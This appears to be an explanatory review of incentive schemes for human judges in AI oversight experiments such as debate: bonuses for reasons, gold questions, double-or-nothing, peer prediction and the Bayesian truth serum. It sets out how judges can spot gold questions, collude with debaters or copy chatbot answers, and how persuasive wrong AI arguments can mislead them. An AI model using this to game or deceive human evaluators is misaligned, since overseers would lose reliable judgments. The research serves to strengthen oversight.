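Software can check whether a copied passage appears in the source, but free-written reasons are harder to check. Kutlu and colleagues cite earlier work by Alonso, who found that when he required comments, many workers submitted unhelpful text that was difficult to remove automatically.

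### A bonus for good reasons

Researchers can discourage filler by paying more for better reasons. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, paid crowdworkers 5 cents for writing an argument and promised another 5 cents if it was high quality. The workers judged whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place, using a set of rules that included the assumption that national officials live in the country they serve.

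The procedure had three steps, each paying 5 cents. A worker answered the question, justified the answer, and then read an argument for the opposite answer and decided whether to switch. A correct answer at the last step earned another 5 cents.

In one experiment, 51 workers who only answered the questions got 59% right, while 116 who completed all three steps got 71% right. The second group's first answers, given before they read the opposing argument, were already right 66% of the time. Drapeau and colleagues suggest that having to justify their answers caused some of the improvement.

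Other explanations are possible. By the second question, these workers had already read an opposing argument about the first, which may have taught them how to apply the rules. They also earned at least three times as much per question. And all the sentences came from a set of 20 difficult ones for which the correct answer was "yes", so a procedure that only made workers more likely to say yes would also have raised their scores.

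A quality bonus rewards whatever the graders like, which may not be good judgment. One sentence mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice", and the question was whether Bush had lived in the United States. A worker with a high overall score argued that this Bush might have led some other country, while a worker with a low score wrote only "He was president". The high scorer's reason is more elaborate but supports the wrong answer.

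Graders who know the correct answer can mark down a well-argued mistake, but the payment then becomes partly an accuracy bonus. An argument that misled the judge may also mislead graders who don't know the answer.

### A bonus for changing another judge's mind

Researchers could instead test a reason by showing it to a second judge, and pay the writer if that judge switches to the correct answer. This makes filler less profitable, because "N/A" is unlikely to change the second judge's mind. It also encourages persuasion, and the writer loses nothing if the second judge is persuaded to switch to a wrong answer.

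In another experiment by Drapeau and colleagues, workers answered a question and then read an opposing argument, written either by another worker or by the researchers. They switched answers 20% of the time after reading a worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one by the researchers. About the same share of switches went to the correct answer in both cases, so the more persuasive arguments produced more corrections but also more new mistakes. In an early prototype, bad arguments led almost as many workers away from a correct answer as good arguments led towards one.

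A penalty for misleading the reader would help, and a proper scoring rule can set its size. Suppose a reader thinks the writer's answer is 40% likely to be right before reading the reason and 70% likely afterwards. Under a quadratic rule that pays up to a dollar, the reader's score rises from 64 to 91 cents if the answer is right and falls from 84 to 51 cents if it is wrong. If the writer receives the change in the reader's score, the writer gains 27 cents or loses 33, and so can expect to gain from convincing the reader only if more than 55% sure of the answer.

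Because the scoring rule is proper and the reader's starting score is fixed, the writer's expected pay is highest when the reader ends up with the writer's credence. A writer who is 70% sure therefore has no reason to make the reader certain. But the researchers need an answer key and a way to collect penalties. Also, a writer whose reader already holds the same credence can expect to earn nothing, however good the reason.

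Researchers can also pay people to discuss a question without rewarding them for winning. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) used mostly the same questions as Drapeau and colleagues, but paired crowdworkers who disagreed and let them argue in a live chat. Each worker earned 50 cents per discussion, regardless of who changed their mind. Workers in a comparison group earned 5 cents for reading a single opposing argument and reconsidering.

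Discussion raised workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for reconsidering after a single argument. But a discussion took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, including waiting for replies, while reconsidering took about 14 seconds.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues gave 12 workers word puzzles with up to ten possible answers. Workers received 20 cents for each correct answer, 50 cents for each discussion, and another 25 cents if they held the correct answer when the discussion ended. The last bonus pays people for giving up a wrong answer as well as for defending a right one. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, but every worker was offered the same bonuses, so nobody can tell how much the money contributed.

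Neither test involved anyone assigned to defend a wrong answer. The puzzles may also have been unusually well suited to discussion, since a player can often see that an answer is right once someone explains the connection between the words. A judge who cannot see the story under debate cannot check an answer this way.

### Writing a reason and being paid for it

To measure the effect of paying for reasons, researchers would need to compare two groups that are both required to write reasons and earn about the same overall. Only one group would be able to earn more by writing better reasons. Adding a third group that wrote no reasons would show the effect of writing them. None of the experiments by McDonnell, Kutlu, Drapeau, Chen and their colleagues makes the first of these comparisons.

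The relevance study comes closest to isolating the effect of writing, because workers in the main experiment earned 5 cents with or without a rationale. The pilot paid double for rationales and showed much the same pattern, but it was much smaller and used different pages, so comparing the two doesn't properly test the effect of the extra pay. The improvement in the main experiment shows that rationales can accompany better judgments even without extra pay.

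Asking for reasons does not always help. Chang and colleagues found in 2017 that written justifications alone did not make crowdworkers more accurate at labelling images, according to Kutlu and colleagues. This may be because judges can write a justification without looking at the source again, whereas they have to go back to it to copy a passage. If so, asking a debate judge to mark the decisive quotation may be more useful than asking for a written explanation.

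### Choosing judges by their reasons

Researchers can also use judges' written reasons to decide whom to give more work. A place in a long study may be worth far more to a judge than a 5-cent bonus. But once the selection is over, judges lose this incentive to write good reasons unless researchers keep reading them.

Drapeau and colleagues tried to identify "discerning workers", who would respond to good arguments and resist bad ones. They measured the complexity of each worker's justifications on five trial questions, using the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a standard readability formula:

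grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Workers counted as discerning if at least four of their five justifications scored above the median. After reading opposing arguments, discerning workers were right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for all workers. Their first answers were no more accurate than other people's, at 63% compared with 66%. The formula seems to have identified people who used counterarguments well rather than people who were initially better at the task.

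The researchers then simulated spending up to $1.20 per question on different procedures. With discerning workers, the full procedure reached 84% accuracy. Collecting more simple answers and combining them statistically reached only about 64%, because the majority was often wrong on these questions. Workers took a median of 25 minutes to finish 20 sentences with the full procedure and 15 minutes when they only gave answers.

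Chen and colleagues tried the same filter in their own pilots, but it left far fewer workers without improving their quality. They replaced it with a training course and a quiz. During the training, workers chose the best justification from a list and received feedback on their choice.

The filter would also be easy to cheat if workers knew about it. Joining two ten-word sentences into one raises the grade by 3.9 without adding anything to the argument. Drapeau and colleagues applied their filter after the workers had finished, so the link between complexity and accuracy in their data comes from people who had no reason to inflate their grades.

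In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people through an annotation company to judge debates between AI models. They trained the recruits and kept 21 after a test phase, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and how good their explanations were, as assessed by people. They did not select judges by their number of correct answers, because they wanted a method that would work without an answer key.

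The two criteria partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A judge who guesses what others will say still has to explain the choice, and a fluent writer with odd opinions will score badly on agreement. But so will a judge who is the only one to notice that a persuasive answer is wrong. Because the selection removed nearly a third of the recruits, the experiment is closer to a best-case study than to a test of typical workers.

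### Scoring reasons against other people's reasons

Researchers can also compare judges' reasons automatically. McDonnell and colleagues expected accurate workers to choose similar passages, so they measured how many characters each pair of passages for a page had in common. They set the cutoff for each page by rounding its highest similarity down to the nearest tenth (0.87 became 0.8, for example), and kept only the judgments whose passages were at least that similar to another worker's. This filtering raised the accuracy of five combined judgments from 92% to 96%.

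The benefit may not be reliable. When Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 more judgments with rationales in *Crowd vs. Expert*, the same kind of filtering lowered accuracy.

The researchers used similarity to discard judgments, not to set pay. If pay depended on similarity, judges would earn more for choosing the passage that others are likely to choose, which is often the first plausible one on the page. They would earn less for reading further and finding a passage that reversed the meaning, such as the one about the invoice in the Pashkov story.

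Counting shared characters also penalises people who make the same point in different words. A language model allows a more flexible comparison, because it can estimate how likely a piece of text is in a given context. One judge's reason, *x*, could then earn a score for how much it helps the model predict another judge's reason, *y*:

score = log₂ *P*(*y* | *x*, transcript) − log₂ *P*(*y* | transcript)

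If reading *x* makes *y* four times as likely, the score is 2 bits. A comment such as "this side was more convincing" fits almost any debate, so it should add little. Because the model has the transcript in both cases, a judge also gains little by summarising it. The score rewards a judge for identifying which points in the transcript mattered to someone else.

This works only if the judges write separately, the other judge gives an honest reason, and the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate. It also assumes that when judges notice the same thing, it's because that thing bears on the answer, which can be false when a wrong answer is persuasive. If one misleading quotation convinces most of the judges, their reasons will predict one another well, and the few who explain why the quotation is misleading will tend to earn less.

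## Paying for accuracy when the right answer is unknown

A company that hires people to compare chatbot answers usually doesn't know which answers are better, so it cannot pay an accuracy bonus or apply a proper scoring rule to every judgment. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), AI companies currently rely on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts. To make up for the missing answers, researchers have proposed scoring judges on a few questions with known answers or scoring them against one another.

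### How gold questions work

Suppose a share *g* of the items are gold questions, and each pays *B* if the judge answers it correctly. To a judge who cannot tell which items are gold, a correct answer to any item is worth *gB* on average. If one item in ten is gold and each gold item pays $4, a correct answer is worth 40 cents on average, the same as the bonus in the single-turn debate study.

The two schemes also cost the same. A judge who gets 80% of 100 items right expects to earn $32 from either. But under the gold scheme, pay depends on only ten answers, so it typically varies by about $5 from batch to batch, compared with $1.60 if every answer counts. The company also pays for work on questions it has already answered. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, argue that checking enough known answers to motivate people on a large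 scale wastes a lot of effort.

### How judges recognise gold questions

The expected reward of *gB* disappears if judges can spot the gold questions, because they can answer those carefully and guess the rest. Even partial recognition reduces it sharply. If one item in ten is gold and a judge can spot 80% of them, only about 2% of the remaining items are gold. With a $4 bonus, a correct answer to one of the remaining items is worth about 9 cents on average instead of 40.

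Judges may recognize a gold question by its wording or because it is much easier than the other items. Telling judges immediately whether they answered a gold question correctly also reveals that it was gold, and they can then tell other judges.

Judges can also find gold questions by comparing notes. Suppose each judge sees 45 ordinary items from a stock of 10,000 and 5 gold questions from a stock of 20. Two judges will share about 1.25 gold questions on average but only 0.2 ordinary items, so a shared item is about 86% likely to be gold. With a stock of 1,000 gold questions, most shared items would be ordinary. In 2018, Checco, Bates and Demartini described a way to attack gold questions, and Liu and colleagues cite their paper when warning against using too few gold questions.

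### Gold questions for people who rate chatbot answers

Liu and colleagues argue that gold questions should look like the other items and have answers that are almost certain. Many comparisons of chatbot answers lack that certainty. In one of their examples, a careful judge could prefer either of two reasonable answers about the history of the bed.

To find suitable questions, they used a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which answer people will prefer, and picked the pairs for which its confidence was highest. They tested the result with 90 people from the recruitment site Prolific. Each judge chose the safer chatbot answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold, and a judge who got both right earned a bonus of half the base payment.

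For half of the judges, the gold questions looked like all the others. For the rest, the researchers added a sentence to the same two questions to identify them as attention checks and state which answer to choose. The table shows the judges' accuracy on the seven ordinary questions.

| Type of gold question | Judges who got both gold questions right | Judges who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
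| Hidden among the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Openly labelled | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Hidden gold questions separated careful judges from careless ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 7. But with seven ordinary items per judge, these gaps are only about 0.8 and 0.5 of a question. Liu and colleagues also suggest that hidden gold questions influenced judges' behavior more. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every judge could earn the bonus and the gaps may only reflect who was careful to begin with. A group with no bonus would have shown whether the money made anyone more careful.

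With more gold questions, a company can measure a judge's work more precisely, but judges can adapt to that too. Liu and colleagues model a judge who earns a bonus for passing a test based on gold questions. If the test is very precise, a judge whose work is well above the pass mark can ease off with almost no risk of failing. As the number of gold questions grows, the judge's effort therefore moves towards the lowest level that still passes. The company has to set the pass mark close to the quality it wants, where luck still affects who passes. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies a similar model, in which a company offers a contract and the judge then chooses the quality of the work.

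### Why easy gold questions do not reward catching subtle errors

Gold questions with obvious answers are fair, but they only reward judges for getting easy choices right. In the Prolific experiment, the reward model gave its preferred answer a probability above 99.99% for both gold questions. One asked how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad. One answer advised against it and the other explained how, so judges could pick the safer one at a glance.

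Suppose a judge who skims gets 95% of obvious items right and 50% of items with subtle errors, while careful reading raises these figures to 97% and 75%. If one item in ten is gold and pays $2 for a correct answer, a correct answer is worth 20 cents on average. Careful reading then earns the judge less than half a cent more per item if all the gold questions are obvious, but 5 cents more if they contain subtle errors. When all the gold questions are obvious, judges can also work out that difficult-looking items are never gold, so they have no financial reason to spend time on them.

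To create harder gold questions, someone must first find the subtle errors in the answers. A company could ask experts to do this, or have them plant errors in good answers, though planted errors may be easier to spot than an AI model's own. If the company selects gold questions with a reward model, the model may be confidently wrong about the same answers that mislead people, and the company would then pay judges for making the model's mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the questions the model selects.

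*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check judges' reliability without gold questions. The researchers show each person answers from two AI models, one known to be better, and estimate the person's reliability from their preferences. The method is meant for filtering and weighting ratings from unpaid users, but a company could also base pay on it. Judges would then earn more if they usually preferred the better model's answer, even when that answer was persuasive but wrong.

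### Double or nothing

Judges paid only for correct gold answers have no reason to admit that they don't know. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a payment rule that encourages people to skip questions when they are unsure. In its example, the reward starts at 10 cents and there are three gold questions. Each correct answer doubles the reward, a skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. A judge who answers all three correctly earns 80 cents.

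The researchers can choose the confidence *T* above which they want judges to answer. A correct answer then multiplies the reward by 1/*T*, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. If a judge is correct with probability *p*, answering multiplies the expected reward by *p*/*T* and skipping leaves it unchanged, so answering is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *T*. Doubling the reward sets *T* at 50%, which gives judges no reason to skip a question with two possible answers, because the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right. For one such task, recognising the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs, Shah and Zhou instead multiplied the reward by 1.5, which sets *T* at 67%.

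The rule looks harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule gives the right incentive to skip and also meets one mild condition, which is that a judge whose attempted gold answers are all wrong gets the minimum payment. The argument has three steps:

1. A judge whose confidence is exactly *T* must be indifferent between answering and skipping. The payment for skipping therefore equals *T* times the payment for a correct answer plus (1 − *T*) times the payment for a wrong one, whatever happened on the other gold questions.
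2. Suppose a judge has answered one gold question wrongly and is considering another. If the minimum is zero, skipping pays nothing, and so does a second wrong answer. The equation then requires a correct answer to pay nothing too. One mistake therefore wipes out the reward.
3. Since a wrong answer always pays nothing, the equation says that a correct answer pays 1/*T* times as much as skipping.

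The table compares this rule with one that adds up separate payments for each gold question. Both rules use three gold questions with two possible answers each, a *T* of 67% and a top payment of 80 cents. The additive rule pays 26.7 cents for each correct answer, 17.8 cents for each skipped question and nothing for a wrong answer.

| Judge's behaviour | Expected pay, additive rule | Expected pay, multiplying rule |
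|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| Skips every question | 53 cents | 24 cents |
| Answers everything, 70% right | 56 cents | 27 cents |
| Answers everything, 90% right | 72 cents | 58 cents |
| Answers everything, always right | 80 cents | 80 cents |

The multiplying rule pays guessers much less, but a judge who is right 90% of the time still loses the whole reward in 27% of batches. With seven gold questions, that rises to 52%.

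The proof also assumes that a judge's confidence in one answer is independent of the others. Suppose the same adviser recommended all three gold answers, and the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is honest and all three are right, and a 40% chance that all three are wrong. The judge earns an average of 48 cents by accepting them all and 24 cents by skipping them all, so the judge should accept, even though 60% is below the 67% threshold.

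Shah and Zhou tested their rule on Mechanical Turk in 2013 with nine tasks, such as naming dog breeds and transcribing licence plates. For each task, 35 workers earned a fixed amount per correct gold answer, 35 worked under the multiplying rule, and 35 used a version with several levels of confidence. Workers who could skip made fewer errors on the questions they answered, perhaps because they skipped the hard ones. Comparing majority votes among several workers is fairer, and Shah and Zhou did this for the five multiple-choice tasks. The multiplying rule usually led to fewer errors in these votes, often half as many or less, and total pay was similar or lower.

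The group with ordinary pay had no option to skip, so the improvement may have come from the "I'm not sure" button alone. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the rule after a few tasks. The experiments also didn't include anyone arguing for a wrong answer, and a judge who is 95% sure of a persuasive wrong answer will not skip it, whatever the rule.

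### Paying judges for agreeing

When researchers have no gold questions, they can compare judges with one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists peer prediction among the ways to get truthful reports from people who label AI outputs. In the simplest version, a judge earns a bonus when their answer matches that of another judge chosen at random.

This works if most judges are right and answer honestly. But if a persuasive wrong answer fools 70% of judges, reporting that answer earns the bonus 70% of the time, while reporting the right one earns it 30% of the time. With a 40-cent bonus, the wrong answer pays 28 cents on average and the right one pays 12. A judge who spots the error and realises that most others have not would earn more by reporting the wrong answer.

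Agreement pay can also reward judges who don't read the AI outputs. If they all accept every output, they always agree and always earn the bonus.

### Subtracting agreement that would happen by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh designed a payment that removes the reward for blind agreement. It applies to questions with two possible verdicts, such as accepting or rejecting an AI output, and works as follows:

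1. The researchers pick another judge who assessed the same output. The first judge scores 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't.
2. They look at other outputs that only one of the two judges assessed, and calculate how often each judge accepted them. Call these shares *x* and *y*.
3. If the judges accepted outputs at random at these rates, they would agree with probability *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The researchers subtract this from the score.
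4. They multiply the result by an amount of money large enough to cover the cost of careful work.

If two judges each accept 80% of outputs, they would agree 68% of the time by chance. Subtracting 0.68 from 1 for a match and from 0 for a mismatch gives scores of 0.32 and −0.68. Judges who accept everything always agree, but their chance agreement is also 100%, so they score zero. Judges who toss coins also score zero on average. Adding a fixed amount to every payment keeps anyone from owing money.

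For a judge with accuracy *p*, compared with judges whose accuracy is *q*, the expected score is

2(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) · *s*(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the share of outputs that are actually correct. If half of the outputs are correct and everyone is 80% accurate, the score averages 0.18. A judge who improves to 90% while the others stay at 80% averages 0.24, so careful work pays even though nobody has the key.

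Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if all the other judges work hard and answer honestly, each judge does best by doing the same. No other stable pattern pays more if judges treat all items alike. It is also stable for everyone to guess, since no judge gains by being the only careful one. To prevent this, researchers can occasionally compare each judge with a trusted one. Even a small chance of being compared gives judges a reason to read, if the payment is large enough.

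These methods all require judges who are right more than half the time when they try. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest screening judges on sample tasks, but a judge who passes on ordinary questions may still fall for a persuasive wrong answer. If half of the outputs are correct and the other judges are only 30% accurate, a judge who is 90% accurate scores −0.16 on average, while one who is also 30% accurate scores +0.08.

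The correction also fails when only a few outputs are misleading. Suppose judges accept half of all outputs, so chance agreement is 50%, and 70% of them accept a particular wrong answer. A judge who accepts it scores 0.2 on average, and one who rejects it scores −0.2. Simple agreement pay would give them 0.7 and 0.3, which is the same gap of 0.4, because the correction is calculated from other outputs and subtracts 0.5 from both scores.

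Occasional comparisons with a trusted judge don't solve this problem. If trusted judges are 95% accurate, they would have to supply about 31% of the comparisons on that output before a paid judge earned more by rejecting it than by accepting it, so the researchers would be doing much of the judging themselves.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In the Bayesian truth serum, a method the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, each judge gives an answer and predicts how many other judges will give each answer. Judges then earn money for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. This can reward a minority answer, which paying for agreement cannot do.

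The score for an answer is

log₂(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the predictions. Judges also earn a score for their prediction, which is highest when it matches the actual shares. The idea behind the method is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Those who hold an opinion therefore tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, and so expect it to beat the average prediction.

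In the invented cases below, 70% of judges choose a persuasive wrong answer and 30% choose the right one. The cases differ only in what the judges predict.

| Case | Judge's answer | Predicted share choosing the wrong answer | Score for answer | Score for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority knows it is a minority | Wrong | 90% | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Minority knows it is a minority | Right | 70% | +1.11 | 0 |
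| Minority thinks the error is obvious | Wrong | 70% | +0.54 | 0 |
| Minority thinks the error is obvious | Right | 20% | −0.42 | −0.84 |

The method can therefore still reward the right answer when most judges make the same mistake, provided the judges who notice it know that most others will not. A judge who nearly fell for the argument may well realise this. If the judges who notice the mistake expect everyone else to notice it too, the right answer will be rarer than predicted and they will earn less. They would still have reason to answer honestly the first time, since they expect to be in the majority, but after being paid less they would learn not to. If every judge accepts the wrong answer, the method cannot reward the right one because nobody has given it.

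The theory also assumes that there are very many judges and that they start with the same expectations. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that paying a large crowd to judge every item is often too expensive. A later version works with small groups, but judges can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train AI models, calls the assumption of shared expectations unrealistic and proves that it isn't needed when the pool is large and diverse. A diverse pool could also make a shared mistake less likely, but judges who report honestly can still be wrong.

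The truth serum has had some success with human participants. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes surveys that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, and the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them. Paying people according to their scores made their answers more truthful. In the website experiment by Shaw and colleagues, the two best schemes were the truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers.

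These results are encouraging for researchers who want to discourage bluffing and careless answers. Someone who claims to know an invented brand can often tell, if they think about it, that they don't. But a judge who believes a persuasive wrong answer is already being honest, so paying for honesty gives them no reason to change their answer.

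## Earning the bonus without judging

An accuracy bonus pays for a correct answer however the judge got it. A judge can earn it by weighing the arguments, but also by finding the source online, asking a chatbot or copying from another judge.

Suppose a judge who guesses between two answers is right 50% of the time, one who reads for 75 seconds is right 65% of the time, and one who spends 30 seconds asking a chatbot is right 95% of the time. The judge values time at a third of a cent per second, so the time spent reading is worth 25 cents and the time spent asking is worth 10. With a 40-cent bonus for a correct answer, reading adds only 6 cents to expected pay, which isn't worth the time, but asking adds 18 cents, which is. A $2 bonus makes reading worthwhile, but the judge then gains only 5 cents from reading, after subtracting the value of the time, and 80 cents from asking. Many judges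 will follow the rules anyway, but a bonus large enough to motivate careful reading can give judges a much stronger motive to cheat.

### Routes to the answer

In the two-turn debate study, Parrish and colleagues gave judges five minutes with the arguments and the story. Their published example uses a story that is free to read online at Project Gutenberg, so a judge could have found the full text by searching for one of the quotations. Judges also saw the question and both answers before they started the timer, so they could have begun searching early. It seems unlikely that many judges did this, because they chose the correct answer at most 75% of the time in any condition.

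A chatbot makes cheating easier because the judge can paste in the debate and ask which side is right, even if the story isn't online.

Judges can also share answers. In the single-turn debate study, several people judged each question and got immediate feedback, so someone with two accounts could have guessed with the first, earning 35 cents on average, and then earned a guaranteed 55 cents with the second. In one Mechanical Turk survey, 11% of respondents had either evaded its location requirements or used several devices from the same internet address, though some of those sharing an address may have been different people in one household.

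A judge might even make a deal with a debater. In the two-turn study, a writer defending a wrong answer earned 75 cents if the judge chose it or abstained. Under the simpler payment scheme, a judge who was certain of the right answer would lose 45 cents by abstaining, while the writer would gain 75, leaving 30 cents for them to share. The two would have had to find each other first, and there is no sign that anyone made such a deal.

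Judges can also use clues in a study's design without breaking any rules. After the pilot, several judges told Parrish and colleagues that they had chosen the option with more detailed answers. This may have helped a little, because when the researchers rated the writers' work out of 10, arguments for correct answers averaged 7.5 and those for wrong answers 7.2. The gap was wider for counter-arguments, at 7.9 and 7.1. But an AI system can produce any amount of detail, so it will easily mislead a judge who relies on it. Immediate feedback helps judges find such shortcuts, so some of the improvement during the single-turn study may have come from learning them. Researchers can check for this by calculating how often a simple rule, such as choosing the longer argument, gives the right answer.

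### How often people look things up

Much of the evidence on people looking up answers comes from online surveys of political knowledge, which usually pay nothing extra for correct answers. Clifford and Jerit (2016), in *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys*, asked people in ten samples whether they had used outside help. Between 24% and 41% of students said they had, compared with 14% of university staff, 14% of a YouGov polling panel, and 4% to 7% of Mechanical Turk workers.

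Clifford and Jerit suggest that people look up answers partly to feel knowledgeable, and that students on social science courses may care more than most about knowing politics. But crowdworkers lose money by searching, because they could spend that time on another paid task.

But people may not admit to looking things up. In *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys*, DeBell used catch questions, which are so obscure that anyone who answers correctly almost certainly looked up the answer. (The catch trials in the single-turn debate study were different, because they were easy.) One question asked for the year of *Geer v. Connecticut*, a Supreme Court case that even lawyers rarely know. Without an instruction not to search, 17% to 29% of participants answered such questions correctly. In one sample, 75% of those who had looked up the answer admitted it. In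 another, 30% admitted it, 19% denied it and the rest didn't answer.

The low figures for Mechanical Turk are therefore doubtful, especially as workers may fear losing their pay if they admit to looking up answers. DeBell cites an experiment by Motta and colleagues in which 25% of Mechanical Turk workers appeared to have looked up the answers to catch questions. *Data Collection in a Flat World* (Goodman, Cryder and Cheema, 2013) compared Mechanical Turk workers with students and members of the public, and found that the workers were more likely to search for answers even when correct answers earned nothing.

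### Does a bonus increase lookups?

If crowdworkers on flat pay avoid searching because it takes time, a bonus for correct answers should make them search more. The experiments that measured lookups most directly don't test this, because neither Clifford and Jerit nor DeBell varied the pay.

Other researchers have varied the pay but had to infer whether people searched. In 2008, Prior and Lupia offered some survey participants $1 for each correct answer to a political question, with a one-minute limit. These participants got more answers right than an unpaid group. The money seemed to have made them think harder, but DeBell points out that it may have motivated them to search instead. A minute would have been long enough to search, because most lookups in one of DeBell's earlier studies took 33 to 37 seconds.

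In surveys about economic facts, paying people for correct answers made them more accurate on one fact but not on another. Responses clustered at particular answers, which suggested that some of the improvement came from people using search engines.

The same doubt affects experiments that use well-known puzzles. Ludwig and Achtziger (2021), in *Cognitive misers on the web*, note that people can easily find the answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test online, which includes a version of the bat-and-ball puzzle. If a bonus raises scores on the test, participants may have thought harder or looked up the answers.

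Accuracy bonuses therefore plausibly increase lookups, but the size of the increase is unknown. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign judges to flat pay or a bonus and give both groups catch questions. They would have to pay the bonus on the catch questions too, or judges might search only on the questions that earned it.

### Chatbot use by crowdworkers

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowdworkers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. The estimate dates from less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it is a poor guide to present use. A chatbot also saves a lot of typing when summarising, whereas a judge who only chooses between two answers can click at random. An accuracy bonus and a required written rationale each give that judge a reason to ask a chatbot.

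Chatbot use is also harder to detect among judges than among writers. Veselovsky and colleagues could check the summaries for signs of machine writing, but a click on answer A looks the same whether the judge or a chatbot chose it.

### How outside help distorts an oversight experiment

In a test of AI oversight, the judge is supposed to have only the help that the procedure provides, whereas in most paid work an employer may not mind how a worker finds the right answer. If the judge consults a second AI model, the experiment also measures that model's ability, and in real use there may be no second model that anyone can trust.

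Outside help can make a useless procedure look effective. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time with or without a debate, and a chatbot is right 90% of the time. If 10% of the judges without a debate copy the chatbot's answer, their group scores 63%. If 40% of the debate judges copy it, perhaps because the quotations make the story easy to find, their group scores 72%. The researchers would report that debate raised accuracy by nine percentage points when it had no effect. Hiring more judges would only make the researchers more confident in the false result.

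If the same share of judges in both groups cheats with a chatbot, the cheating hides part of any real difference between the groups, much as guessing does. But unlike guessers, judges who use a good chatbot raise the average score and pass attention checks. They can also answer gold questions and write fluent rationales. Screening may even favour them, whether researchers select judges by accuracy, as Parrish and colleagues did after the two-turn pilot, or by agreement and explanations, as Khan and colleagues did.

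Stated credences can expose some of this cheating. Judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues nearly always began close to 50%, which suggests that few had looked up the answer beforehand, though they could still have done so during the debate. Researchers could adapt the catch question by asking about a part of the story that no debater mentions. An honest judge should be close to 50%, so a judge who puts 99% on the right answer has probably seen the story. If judges choose between two answers instead of stating credences, researchers need several such questions, because a guesser has a 50% chance of getting one right but only a 3% chance of getting five out of five.

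### Asking judges not to cheat

The cheapest remedy is to ask people not to use outside sources. Clifford and Jerit compared several ways of asking with 845 students. All the students saw a standard introduction, and three of the four groups also saw such a request.

| What students saw | Said they had looked up an answer | Average correct out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 41% | 5.1 |
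| Request that acknowledged how hard it is to remember facts | 22% | 4.5 |
| Request and a 30-second limit per question | 16% | 4.3 |
| Request and a yes-or-no question asking them to agree | 10% | 4.4 |

The fall in scores suggests that students did search less. But people who have promised not to search may be less willing to admit that they did, so part of the promise's lead may come from more lying. DeBell found that among people who looked up an answer, only 56% admitted it if they had been told not to look, compared with 75% if they had received no instruction.

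Catch questions avoid this problem. In DeBell's experiments, an instruction alone cut the lookup rate from 17–29% to 6–11%. Adding a request for a promise reduced lookups from 5.6% to 1.9% on one catch question, but on another in the same study the rate was slightly higher with the request (8.1%) than without it (7.0%). The lowest rate on that second question was 3%, in a group that received the instruction, the request for a promise, and a reminder after any correct answer to the first catch question.

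Some of the effect may have come from fear of getting caught, because the instruction in most of the experiments warned that a correct answer to certain questions would show that the participant had looked it up. Judges could receive the same warning. It costs almost nothing, and Clifford and Jerit found that people asked for a promise were no less interested in taking another survey. However, participants in these studies gave up no money by complying, and a judge who stands to lose a $2 bonus may find the promise harder to keep.

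Asking workers not to use chatbots also has some effect. In a later experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues found that about 30% of crowdworkers used a language model when given no instructions about it. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

### Time limits, unsearchable material and supervision

Time limits are a poor way to stop judges from looking up answers, because reading arguments takes longer than a search. Students who admitted searching took a median of 27 seconds per question, within the 30-second limit that Clifford and Jerit tested. In the pilot of the two-turn study, the better judges took a median of 73 seconds just to assess the first arguments. Parrish and colleagues set a five-minute limit so that judges would have enough time even for long questions. That would also give many of them time to consult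 a chatbot, but a limit short enough to prevent this would force honest judges to guess.

Material that is hard to search for can be more effective. In two studies, DeBell asked what office an obscure politician held. About 10% of participants answered correctly if they saw his name, but no more than 1% did if they saw only his photograph. This protection has weakened since 2020 because common chatbots can now interpret photographs. For debates, researchers could commission new stories or use unpublished documents. That costs more than using a public collection, and the material loses its value if it leaks. It also only stops judges from searching for the source. They can still show a chatbot the debate itself, by photographing the screen if necessary.

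Supervised sessions deal with most of these routes. Clifford and Jerit (2014) randomly assigned participants to complete a study in a laboratory or online. According to DeBell, 11% of the online group admitted to browsing the web during the study, compared with 1% of the laboratory group. The two groups hardly differed in attention, so supervision seems to have prevented lookups without making people more careful in other ways. The cost of rooms, staff and scheduling is manageable for 20 judges but hard to manage for several hundred crowdworkers in different countries.

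### Would smaller bonuses help?

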